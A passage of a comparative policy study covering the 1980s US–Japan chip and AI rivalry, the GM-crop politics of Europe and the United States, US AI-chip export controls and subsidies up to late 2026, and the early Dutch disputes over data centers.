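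The Fifth Generation project produced working parallel computers and some respected research, but it was a commercial failure. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers needed specialized machines for logic programming. By the time the main project ended in 1992, it was hard to present as a threat to American industry. DARPA's program lost its purpose at about the same time. War on the Rocks puts the program's cost at more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, "before its eventual collapse". The agency had moved much of its effort from AI to high-performance computing.

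American chipmakers recovered without winning back the memory market. Most had abandoned DRAMs in 1985 and concentrated on other products, such as the microprocessors that run personal computers. According to Irwin, the industry's shipments rose from $15.8 billion in 1986 to $29.7 billion in 1991. The political pressure eased as sales improved, even though employment was 175,000 in 1991, down from 192,300 in 1984.

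Memory prices soared in 1988, turning computer makers, who had to buy the chips, against the agreement. In 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a group to oppose it. When the two governments renewed the agreement in 1991, they dropped the provisions against dumping but wrote the 20 percent target into the text. Foreign companies reached that share of the Japanese market in late 1992. By then Japan was entering a long slump. Gallup observes that in 1991 Americans were still nervous about Japanese competition and unaware of the crash. In 2016 only 24 percent considered Japan an economic threat.

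### How a foreign rival changes the politics

The threat from Japan gave Congress a reason to act without a public campaign, an accident or a dispute between the parties. Opposing a foreign rival carries little political risk at home, at least until the sanctions raise prices for domestic buyers. The issue was therefore salient in Congress, but it was never fully politicized, because almost everyone there took the same side and few people outside the industry got involved. The rivalry also pushed policy toward promoting the technology. Critics of military AI raised serious questions, but they were asking for restraint while most of Washington was worried about falling behind.

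Kingdon's theory explains the timing of the AI program better than Downs's does. DARPA's leaders had their own reasons for wanting the money, and Japan gave them a problem they could claim their proposal would solve. The chip dispute fits Wilson's categories. At first, a few companies sought help that a large, mostly inattentive group of buyers would pay for. When the computer makers organized, the dispute became a contest between interest groups.

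Voters may still have mattered indirectly. Members of Congress said they faced a growing clamor over the trade deficit with Japan, which reached $58.6 billion in 1986, and the administration took up the chipmakers' case partly to contain that pressure. Steel and car companies, which employed far more people, won protection from imports in the same decade. The chip industry benefited from concern about jobs, though it had done little to create that concern.

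AI research had no comparable group of voters behind it, so its funding depended heavily on what officials believed about a foreign project. Congress accepted Feigenbaum's warning despite the doubts of most of his colleagues. DARPA's leaders privately shared those doubts but had a financial reason not to press them. A legislature can easily overestimate a rival when the people best able to correct it may gain from the mistake.

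## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

In the mid-1990s Monsanto, an American company, and its competitors began selling crops made with the gene-splicing methods that had alarmed biologists in the 1970s. These genetically modified (GM) crops included soybeans that survive a weedkiller and corn that makes its own insecticide. American farmers planted them and exported part of the harvest to Europe. Within about three years GM food was a national political issue in much of the European Union (EU), while few Americans had noticed it. The crops were the same on both sides of the Atlantic, so their properties can't explain the difference in reaction.

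### Quiet approval in the United States

In the mid-1980s the White House decided that GM crops did not need their own law. Vogel (2001) explains in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* that regulators would judge the product rather than the process used to make it, so they would treat a GM tomato like any other tomato if it was otherwise the same. Three federal agencies divided the work under existing statutes, and Congress took little interest. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found a longer-lasting GM tomato as safe as ordinary tomatoes and required no special label.

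American farmers increased their GM acreage fifteenfold between 1996 and 1998. By late 1999, roughly 60 percent of the food in American grocery stores came from GM seed, but in August 1999 only 33 percent of Americans knew that supermarkets sold any. In a Time magazine poll in January 1999, 81 percent favored mandatory labels. Americans had an opinion on GM food when asked, but the issue had almost no salience.

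### The shocks of 1996

The EU had taken the opposite approach in a 1990 directive, which regulated GM organisms because of how they were made. The directive gave every member state a say before a product went on sale anywhere in the EU, and let a government provisionally ban an approved product if it had reason to think the product was dangerous.

These rules caused little public conflict at first. Two British supermarket chains introduced GM tomato paste in 1995–96, and customers took to it fairly well. According to *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), two unrelated events in 1996 then changed the British public's relationship with the technology.

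The first concerned mad cow disease, or BSE, which destroys the brains of cattle. The British government had insisted for years that the disease posed no danger to people. In March 1996 the health minister announced that a new fatal brain disease in humans had most likely come from infected beef. The EU then banned Britain from exporting beef to any country.

That autumn the first American GM soybeans arrived in European ports. They made up only about 2 percent of the American harvest, but exporters had mixed them with ordinary beans, and more than half of all processed foods contain soy. Shoppers therefore could not avoid them as they could the tomato paste. The German division of the food company Unilever canceled an order for 650,000 tons of soybeans unless the seller could guarantee that none were modified. Greenpeace began its first Europe-wide campaign against GM food.

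### From supermarkets to governments

Austria reacted first. *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public* (Seifert, 2006) traces the dispute there to the country's first field trial of a GM crop, which became a scandal in the spring of 1996. Two supermarket chains declared their products GM-free before the end of the year. Early in 1997, Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM corn that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had just approved with little support from national governments. That April, a popular initiative against the technology drew strong support in Austria. France and Greece banned GM rapeseed varieties in 1998.

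In Britain too, a retailer acted before the political parties did. Iceland, a frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced in early 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own brands. GM food became a party-political issue in the House of Commons only in February 1999, when the Conservative leader, William Hague, called for a moratorium and Prime Minister Tony Blair refused. Days later, The Guardian published a letter from scientists defending Arpad Pusztai, a researcher who had claimed on television that GM potatoes harmed rats. GM food then led the national news for more than a week. After Blair said he ate it, the Daily Mirror called him "The Prime Monster". During the uproar, all the major British food retailers said they would ban GM ingredients from their own brands.

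BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) reports that the EU had approved no GM crop since April 1998. In June 1999 environment ministers met for 20 hours to discuss tighter rules. The Independent reported that France wanted a formal moratorium, but Britain objected that it would be illegal. Instead, France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would have new authorizations suspended until the EU adopted rules for labeling and tracing GM products. Seven other governments promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach", according to eu.dk's *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a Danish reprint of both statements. Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither statement.

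Five of the fifteen governments were enough to halt approvals of genetically modified crops because of the voting rules. France and Italy had 10 votes each in the Council of Ministers, Greece 5, Denmark 3 and Luxembourg 2, a total of 30 out of 87. Approval needed 62 votes, so any group with 26 could block it. The Commission could still approve a crop if the governments failed to reach a decision, but it did not end the halt this way until May 2004.

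During those years the EU tightened its rules. It had begun to require labels on some GM foods in 1997, and in January 2000 it set the labeling threshold at 1 percent GM content. Rules in force from April 2004 also covered animal feed and required companies to trace GM ingredients through the food chain. Vogel observes that shoppers rarely saw labels after the 2000 rule because hardly any GM food was left on the shelves.

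The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The EU denied that a moratorium existed. In September 2006 a panel found that one had existed from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. It also found undue delays for 24 of the 27 products in the complaint, and held that the national bans were not based on proper risk assessments (WTO 2006). The ruling left the EU's strict approval rules in place and did little to expand GM farming in Europe. In 2009 EU farmers grew GM crops on about 95,000 hectares, out of 134 million worldwide.

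### European opinion over time

The European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys have followed opinion on biotechnology since 1991, with about 1,000 interviews in each country. The table gives the percentage of people with an opinion who agreed that GM food should be encouraged.

| Country | Position in June 1999 | 1996 | 1999 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Suspend approvals | 49 | 21 | 14 | 10 |
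| France | Suspend approvals | 43 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Italy | Suspend approvals | 51 | 42 | 42 | 24 |
| Denmark | Suspend approvals | 33 | 33 | 31 | 32 |
| Austria | Precautionary approach | 22 | 26 | 24 | 23 |
| Germany | Precautionary approach | 47 | 42 | 22 | 22 |
| Spain | Precautionary approach | 66 | 58 | 53 | 35 |
| Britain | Neither | 52 | 37 | 35 | 44 |

Support for GM food collapsed in Greece and fell sharply in France and Britain, but it barely changed in Denmark and Austria, where most people were skeptical from the start. Government policy also didn't always match public opinion. In 1999 Italians supported GM food slightly more than Britons did, yet Italy, unlike Britain, helped to block approvals.

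Optimism about biotechnology in general fell to a low of 41 percent in 1999 but had recovered to about its 1991 level by 2005, according to CORDIS's *Europeans becoming more optimistic about biotechnology, survey finds*. Europeans had come to distinguish medical uses, which they mostly welcomed, from GM food.

### American labeling votes and the 2016 law

American critics of GM crops had their best opportunity in 1999. In May, Cornell University researchers reported that an insect-resistant corn could kill the larvae of monarch butterflies. Congress held its first hearings on GM food, and a member introduced a labeling bill. Frito-Lay, McDonald's and a few other companies stopped using GM ingredients. In 2000, a GM corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed turned up in taco shells. These focusing events led to very little. International campaign groups were trying to repeat their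 European success, but Seifert finds that public pressure in the United States never had a comparable political effect.

Labeling advocates then turned to state ballots. Oregon voters rejected mandatory labels by 70 to 30 percent in 2002, and four more measures failed between 2012 and 2014.

| Vote | Against–for (percent) | Spending against and for labels |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2012 | 51–49 | About six to one |
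| Washington, 2013 | 51–49 | More than $22 million to more than $8 million |
| Colorado, 2014 | 66–34 (early count) | More than 18 to one |
| Oregon, 2014 | 50–50, a margin of 837 votes after a recount | More than $20 million to about $7 million |

The spending figures for California and Washington come from Governing (2013), and those for Colorado and Oregon from WholeFoods Magazine. Most of the money against labels came from food manufacturers and from seed companies such as Monsanto and DuPont. Labels did worst where their supporters were most outspent, but California's vote was close despite a gap of six to one. Four states are too few to isolate the effect of money. The advertisements probably changed some minds. It is also easier to tell a pollster that one favors a label than to vote for one after hearing that it will raise food prices.

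After fighting mandatory labels on genetically modified (GM) food for years, the food industry accepted a mild national requirement to get rid of a stricter state one. Vermont's legislature passed a labeling law in 2014, and it took effect on July 1, 2016. Food companies did not want separate packaging for a state of about 625,000 people, or different rules in every state that followed. They asked Congress to override state labeling laws, as AI companies later asked it to override state AI laws. Within weeks of the Vermont law taking effect, Congress passed a bill by 63–30 in the Senate and 306–117 in the House, and President Obama signed it on July 29. The law barred states from setting their own GM labeling rules and ordered the Agriculture Department to write a national one, which companies could meet with a code that shoppers scan with a phone.

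### Why the outcomes differed

Vogel finds little evidence that the EU restricted GM crops to protect European farmers, the explanation American exporters might be expected to favor. The EU grew at most 12 percent of the soybeans it used, so it had almost no soy farmers to protect, and restrictions on imports made animal feed more expensive. The French government, the most attentive to farmers, was one of the strongest supporters of GM crops until 1997. The restrictions also hurt European seed companies.

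Vogel attributes resistance to GM food mainly to a series of regulatory failures, above all mad cow disease. Experts had wrongly called one industrial method of producing food safe, and they were now saying the same about another. Between 1996 and 1998, the share of Britons strongly opposed to GM food rose from 29 to 40 percent. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* summarizes a similar argument by the policy scholar Moore, who traces much of the resistance to events with "no direct link to genetic engineering".

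Durant and Lindsey looked for this connection in British newspapers. In January 1999, 25 percent of articles on GM food also mentioned BSE, though the average through early June was 13 percent. They say this strongly confirms that the BSE crisis helped bring on the GM debate. That overstates the evidence, because journalists may just have used a familiar comparison. But they were certainly inviting readers to connect the two.

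The scandal explains why so many countries reacted within three years of one another better than it explains which countries reacted. Europeans were already warier than Americans before the British announcement. In a 1995 survey, 21 percent of American consumers called genetic engineering a serious health hazard, compared with 39 percent in Britain, 60 percent in Austria and 85 percent in Sweden. Austria had not yet found an infected cow when the dispute began there. Portugal had so many that the EU banned its beef exports in 1998, yet GM food never became a major issue there.

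Green parties influenced policy in some countries. Dominique Voynet, a Green, became France's environment minister in 1997 and refused to give written consent to two GM products that had already won approval, which helped reverse French policy. But Germany also had a Green environment minister by 1999 and signed only the milder statement, while Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg joined the block without any Greens in government.

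Press coverage explains even less of the halt in crop approvals. Intense coverage in British newspapers began ten months after the last approval, and Britain opposed a formal moratorium. In France, the popular press paid the subject little attention. The British coverage coincided with retailers' move away from genetically modified food and probably hastened it.

Several comparative studies emphasize retailers. *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) compares similar movements in Britain, where activists effectively closed the market to GM food, and the United States, where they had a negligible impact. It attributes the difference partly to the way each food industry was organized. An earlier article, *Fighting "frankenfoods"* (Schurman, 2004), identifies industry structure as a primary reason for the movement's success in Western Europe. A supermarket that sells food under its own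 name risks its reputation on every ingredient. It can drop an ingredient at little cost if it has other suppliers, and once one chain advertises itself as GM-free, its competitors look careless. Sentience Institute, which studies social movements, similarly concludes that advocacy affects a technology more easily when buyers in the supply chain have more power than sellers.

Retailers could take GM food off the shelves, but they had no vote on crop approvals. European critics influenced those approvals because they could lobby fifteen national governments. Persuading one was enough to get a national ban, and any such ban put the issue on the agenda of the other fourteen. Campaigners mainly tried to persuade national publics, and Seifert concludes that national governments then carried the pressure to the EU. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* says the campaigners' success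 in deflecting the Commission was rare in EU policymaking and depended on peculiar circumstances.

The United States also has many venues where critics can contest decisions, as the opponents of nuclear power had shown. But American law treated GM crops like other crops, so critics had few decisions specific to GM crops to contest. When Vermont acted on its own, as Austria had, Congress could override it with a single law. The European Commission, by contrast, needed the votes of other governments to overturn a national ban, and in 2005 environment ministers refused to let it take legal action against five countries that were keeping their bans.

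Distrust left over from the beef scandal quickly made GM food a public issue, but institutions determined whether that distrust changed the law. Britain had suffered most from mad cow disease, and its newspapers were among the most hostile to GM food. But Blair had a large majority in parliament, so he could refuse a moratorium. He won another landslide in 2001, so the issue evidently did him little harm with voters. British consumers who wanted a halt to new approvals got it because five other governments had declared that they would block new approvals.

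## AI chips: export controls and subsidies since 2018

Governments can restrict advanced AI chips at a much earlier stage than European governments could restrict GM crops, because very few companies can make the chips. European governments could act only when a company wanted to plant or sell a crop. US politicians have therefore argued about chips since 2018 through laws, hearings and presidential deals, though the subject has seldom come up in elections.

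### A supply chain with few companies

Training an AI model takes a vast number of simultaneous calculations. Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the chips for this work but owns no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of Nvidia's advanced chips. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

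According to American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, the United States leads in chip design, while companies in Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea lead in chipmaking machines and factories. Few newcomers can enter the industry, and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that existing suppliers have struggled to keep up with demand.

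The US government claims authority over chips made abroad with American software or equipment, even if the chips never enter the United States. Most foreign chip factories use some of either. In May 2020 the first Trump administration used this claim to cut off Huawei, China's leading chip designer, from TSMC. The claim is harder to enforce against machines that contain few American parts, so the US government also has to persuade its allies to restrict exports of those machines.

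### Controls and subsidies, 2018–2024

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for U.S. export controls on AI chips. Congress passed it as part of the annual defense bill, by 359–54 in the House and 87–10 in the Senate, and President Trump signed it that August. The previous law had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had used emergency powers to keep export controls in force. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) calls the 2018 act the main authority for controlling "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The act lets the Commerce Department decide which goods to restrict, so the department could write all the later chip controls without a vote in Congress.

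Unlike export controls, subsidies needed a vote in Congress, and they divided the parties more. A chip shortage during the pandemic had idled car factories, which gave supporters an argument voters could understand. The Senate passed the CHIPS and Science Act by 64–33 on July 27, 2022, and the House by 243–187 the next day. The act provided $39 billion to help companies build and equip factories, along with a 25 percent tax credit and money for research. Companies that took grants had to promise not to expand advanced production in China for ten years. Most Republicans voted no, and so did Senator Bernie Sanders, who objected to giving public money to profitable companies.

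On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The department rated each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip needed a license if its rating reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, so the company slowed the chip's data link to 400 gigabytes per second and sold that version in China as the A800.

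The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test for the data link and adding a lower performance limit of 2,400 for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was just below the new limit.

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | Rating (speed × 8) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | License required from October 2022 |
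| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | Allowed until late 2023 because of its slower link |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | Allowed until April 2025, then blocked for three months |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Case-by-case licenses since January 2026 |

These rules made Nvidia's product plans a concern of the federal government, and legislators began seeking a say in the controls. In May 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–3 to approve a bill that would extend the Commerce Department's export-control powers to AI models themselves, according to the committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). The bill did not become law.

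### The reversals of 2025 and the Intel stake

The second Trump administration first tightened the controls, telling Nvidia in April 2025 that even the H20 needed a license. It reversed this decision in July, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The arrangement raised legal questions because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 law forbids fees for export licenses.

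In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive 25 percent of the proceeds. ABC News traces the decision to his meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that October. The Commerce Department followed with a rule in January 2026. The administration now collected the money as an import tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. By the department's measure, the H200 is almost seven times as powerful as the chip the department had blocked nine months earlier.

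Trump also changed direction on subsidies. In March 2025 he asked Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act, but Congress kept it and in July raised the tax credit to 35 percent. In August the government bought about 10 percent of Intel, the largest American company that both designs and manufactures advanced processors, but took no seat on the board. It paid $8.9 billion for 433 million shares, using $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips. Sanders welcomed the deal because taxpayers got something in return for the grants, while several free-market Republicans objected. During the 1980s chip dispute, the government helped pay for research but never became a large shareholder in a chipmaker.

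### Where the bills stand

Congress responded to the H20 and H200 decisions by trying to write the controls into law. Its first attempt, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chip companies serve American buyers before foreign ones. Negotiators removed it from the defense bill in December 2025 after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

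Four other bills advanced in the House in early 2026. Only one, the Remote Access Security Act, reached a vote of the full House. It would extend export controls to cloud services, which let a customer use a computer in another country over the internet. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access to* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department doesn't count such services as exports, so a Chinese company can rent a chip that it may not buy. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) reports that all 22 votes against the bill came from Republicans. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports the committee vote on that act, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) reports the vote on the MATCH Act.

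| Bill | Main effect | House action on the separate bill, 2026 | Position on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; requires licenses for other advanced chips | Committee, 42–2, January 21 | In the final defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Makes companies track exported chips and report signs of smuggling | Committee, 42–0, March 26 | In the final defense bill |
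| MATCH Act | Presses allies to restrict more chipmaking machines | Committee, April 22 | In the final defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Allows licensing of cloud access to controlled chips | Full House, 369–22, January 12 | Sent to the Senate; not among the three bills The Business Times lists |

The committee's version of the OVERWATCH Act would also let Congress block a license by joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Congress has a similar power over foreign arms sales. Presidents can veto such resolutions, so in practice Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale the president wanted. The temporary ban on Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, is therefore the stronger part of the bill, though it would not stop H200 sales.

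The defense bill is useful to sponsors because Congress passes one every year, and few members will vote against the whole bill to defeat one part of it. But the leaders of other committees can keep out measures on subjects their committees oversee. This gave Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, a veto over export control measures. Scott first endorsed the chip measures on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

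That day Scott's committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In November he had confirmed a relationship with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's customers in Asia. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, and prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped smuggle chips to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang publicly admitted for the first time at the hearing that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, which the company had long denied. Senators of both parties attacked his judgment.

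The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defense bill on December 8. The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days, but both chambers still had to vote on it and Trump had to sign it.

The scandal fits John Kingdon's account of policy windows well. The House committee had approved all three bills by April, so legislators had proposals ready when attention suddenly rose. The bills already had support in Congress before the scandal, and only two members had opposed any of them in the two committee votes with a published count. Siding with Nvidia probably became politically riskier in November. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors the bills, made this point about the White House in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access to* (2026).

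### How the sides formed

Security conservatives want to treat AI chips like weapons. In June 2026, researchers at the Hudson Institute, the Heritage Foundation and other mostly conservative organizations signed FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a letter to congressional leaders. They argued that the most capable AI requires advanced chips, and that the United States could lose its lead in chips through smuggling, cloud access and weak controls in allied countries. Groups that mainly worry about the dangers of AI, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, also signed. They can support the same bills as the conservatives without agreeing on why the chips are dangerous.

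The size of the American lead is the best evidence for their case. David Feith of the Hudson Institute told Congress in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He cited an estimate that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, or 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the American total. If the estimate is roughly right, Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have no substitute at a similar scale.

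Nvidia's best argument is a longer-term one, that Chinese developers who build on American chips remain dependent on them, and the revenue pays for Nvidia's next designs. A ban would give Huawei a huge protected market and a reason to catch up. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports the same reasoning, and the point that the chips on offer are not the most advanced. Nvidia has also resisted built-in tracking because foreign customers might suspect that the US government could spy on them or switch their chips off.

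Whether Feith or Nvidia is right depends on what limits Huawei. A ban on American chips will help Huawei grow if it lacks customers, but won't help much if it lacks the machinery to make enough chips for them. Huawei's output is low even though Chinese companies complain of shortages, which suggests that machinery matters more for now. This also explains why supporters of chip controls want the MATCH Act, which would keep the machines out of China for longer. The outcome in ten years is less clear, because the controls have given China a strong reason to develop its own machines.

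AI laboratories are among Nvidia's largest customers, but some have opposed it on exports. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. When Anthropic described in 2025 how smugglers had hidden chips, Nvidia dismissed the stories as "tall tales". Sam Altman of OpenAI has been more doubtful that controls can work. The laboratories' security arguments for export limits may be right, but the limits would also benefit them commercially by holding back their Chinese competitors and leaving more chips for American buyers.

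Democrats focused on the deals. A government that gets a quarter of the proceeds has a financial reason to approve sales it recently considered dangerous, and Beijing may conclude that other security rules are for sale too. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill to ban H200 sales. He then voted for the milder OVERWATCH Act, which he thought would at least delay them.

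The White House wanted to be able to bargain with chip exports. In 2025 China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American factories need, and a president with no discretion over chips would have had less to offer in return. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, opposed the OVERWATCH Act for this reason. But Brian Mast, the bill's Republican sponsor, said administration officials had given technical help with its text, which suggests the administration was not wholly united.

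At the same committee meeting in January, members approved the OVERWATCH Act by 42–2. But they split along party lines over a Democratic amendment stating that H200 sales to China endanger national security, which would have amounted to a rebuke of Trump. Republicans were willing to limit what the president could do as long as the text contained no criticism of him. By November, many of them were openly promising tighter controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026).

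### Little sign of voters

Americans support chip controls when polled. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which has campaigned for AI regulation, surveyed 1,023 likely voters about three AI chip security bills. AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 60 to 66 percent favored each bill and 13 to 15 percent opposed it. The questions described each bill in a sentence and gave no argument against it. Even so, AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) records that more than a fifth of respondents were unsure about each bill.

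A second poll found more opposition. The Reagan Institute, a conservative research center, asked Americans just after the midterms whether the government should strictly limit sales of the most advanced chips to China. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that 57 percent said yes and 36 percent said no. Given a choice, 64 percent preferred keeping China from gaining a military advantage, and 24 percent preferred letting American companies sell their technology abroad.

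Both surveys measured opinion, not whether chips would change anyone's vote, and the available signs mostly suggest that they wouldn't. The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) names the war in Iran and relations with Israel as the foreign issues that figured prominently in the midterm campaigns, and doesn't mention chips. Concern about China was also falling, even as Congress prepared stricter controls on chip exports to the country. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) found that more than half the public favored cooperation and engagement, including a growing number of Republicans.

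Some politicians did try to win votes with the issue. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a news conference about chip controls that Senate Democratic leaders held when Xi visited Trump in September 2026, six weeks before the elections. Public First Action, a campaign group that Anthropic had given $20 million, ran ads earlier that year supporting Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a Republican who sponsored chip export bills. There is no good evidence that either effort changed how people voted. The scandal at Nvidia became national news only after election day.

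Subsidies have come closer than export controls to affecting elections, because a factory is built in a particular district. Micron planned to spend up to $100 billion on chip plants near Syracuse, New York, with help from the CHIPS Act. Four days before the 2024 election, House Speaker Mike Johnson visited the area to support Representative Brandon Williams and said that Republicans would probably try to repeal the law. Williams objected, Johnson retracted the remark within hours, and Democrats used it against both of them. Williams lost by about nine points, though he might well have lost anyway, since new district boundaries favored the Democrats.

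A ban on selling chips to China has no such local effect. It closes no factories in most districts, and few people would notice if it failed. It is also a poor campaign issue because voters in both parties agree on it, so a candidate who supports controls will usually face an opponent who does too. The people who care most include a few dozen researchers, some committee chairs, and companies on both sides that can afford lobbyists. They can get what they want without an election, through the Commerce Department or in negotiations over a defense bill thousands of pages long.

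James Q. Wilson's scheme only partly explains this. Controls impose a concentrated cost on Nvidia and offer everyone else a diffuse benefit, so he would expect little to happen until an advocate or a scandal aroused the public. But the bills passed the committee almost unopposed before the scandal. National security seems to have replaced public pressure, as in the Japanese case. Pepper Culpepper's findings fit the later stages better. Nvidia got its way in 2025, when few people were watching the defense bill negotiations, and lost ground in late 2026, when its chief executive was on the evening news.

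Voters could still have some influence that polls would miss. A member of Congress may support export controls just to keep a future opponent from running an easy advertisement about a vote to let China have advanced chips. If many members reason this way, the issue affects legislation even if it never comes up in a campaign.

### Countries that live from chips

In Taiwan, chips are part of the debate over how to protect the island from China. Many Taiwanese think the world's dependence on TSMC makes other countries more likely to defend Taiwan. When TSMC promised in March 2025 to invest another $100 billion in Arizona, opposition politicians accused the government of giving this protection away. The government rejected a proposal by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick to split chip production equally between the two countries.

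The industry's demand for electricity has also revived Taiwan's dispute over nuclear power. In a referendum in August 2025, about 74 percent of voters supported restarting the most recently closed reactor. Supporters said chip factories and AI needed the power. The measure failed because its 4.3 million yes votes fell short of the 5 million the law required.

South Korean parties rarely dispute that the state should help Samsung and SK Hynix, since chips make up about a fifth of the country's exports. They have disagreed over whether to exempt chip researchers from the 52-hour limit on the working week. The conservative People Power Party wanted the exemption, and the Democratic Party, which has closer ties to the unions, opposed it. The dispute delayed a law to support the industry and continued into the presidential election of June 2025. The Democrats won and kept the exemption out of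 the bill.

The Netherlands has to balance ASML's sales against American pressure. The government has never licensed the company to sell its most advanced machines to China, and since September 2023 it has also required licenses for some older ones. The MATCH Act would push the government to go further. At home, ASML became a political issue because of immigration. After anti-immigration parties gained ground in the November 2023 election, parliament moved to cut tax breaks for skilled foreign workers, and the company, which employs thousands of them, hinted that it might expand abroad. In March 2024 the government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven, where ASML has its headquarters.

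## Data centers and AI in the politics of other countries

Data centers compete with other local users for land and electricity. In several countries they became a national issue before the boom in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and code), which began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Singapore stopped approving new sites in 2019, Ireland's energy regulator restricted grid connections in 2021, and the Dutch government halted the largest sites in February 2022. These early disputes had little to do with AI, because most of the data centers stored files and ran ordinary internet services.

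### The Netherlands: Meta's plan at Zeewolde

Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer paused new data centers in 2019. The wider Dutch dispute began in Hollands Kroon, a rural municipality farther north, where Microsoft was expanding. Several thousand people signed a petition against new sites. Residents who already lived among wind turbines came to believe that the turbines' electricity mainly benefited large American companies. According to *Beter beslissen over datacentra* (Masson, van Rooijen and van Est, 2022), regional newspapers covered the subject first, the national newspaper NRC followed with a series in early 2020, and a satirical television program that October drew the attention of national politicians.

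Meta, the owner of Facebook, then proposed a data center on about 165 hectares of farmland at Zeewolde, a small town east of Amsterdam. It would have used as much electricity as a city of 460,000 people, according to DutchNews' *Small Dutch town Zeewolde backs massive Facebook data centre* (2021). On December 16, 2021, the town council voted 11–8 to rezone the land. Supporters pointed to jobs and tax revenue. The councillors of GroenLinks, the green party, voted in favor, which their national leader, Jesse Klaver, called "extraordinarily stupid".

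Dutch policy officially left such decisions to municipalities and provinces. But the newspaper De Telegraaf obtained documents showing that national officials had been involved for some time. In 2020 the economic affairs minister had asked the national grid operator to make a one-time exception to its usual procedure so that Meta could connect. The state also owned nearly half of the site. On December 21 the Senate adopted a motion from the Party for the Animals to suspend the sale of that land until the government had a policy on data centers.

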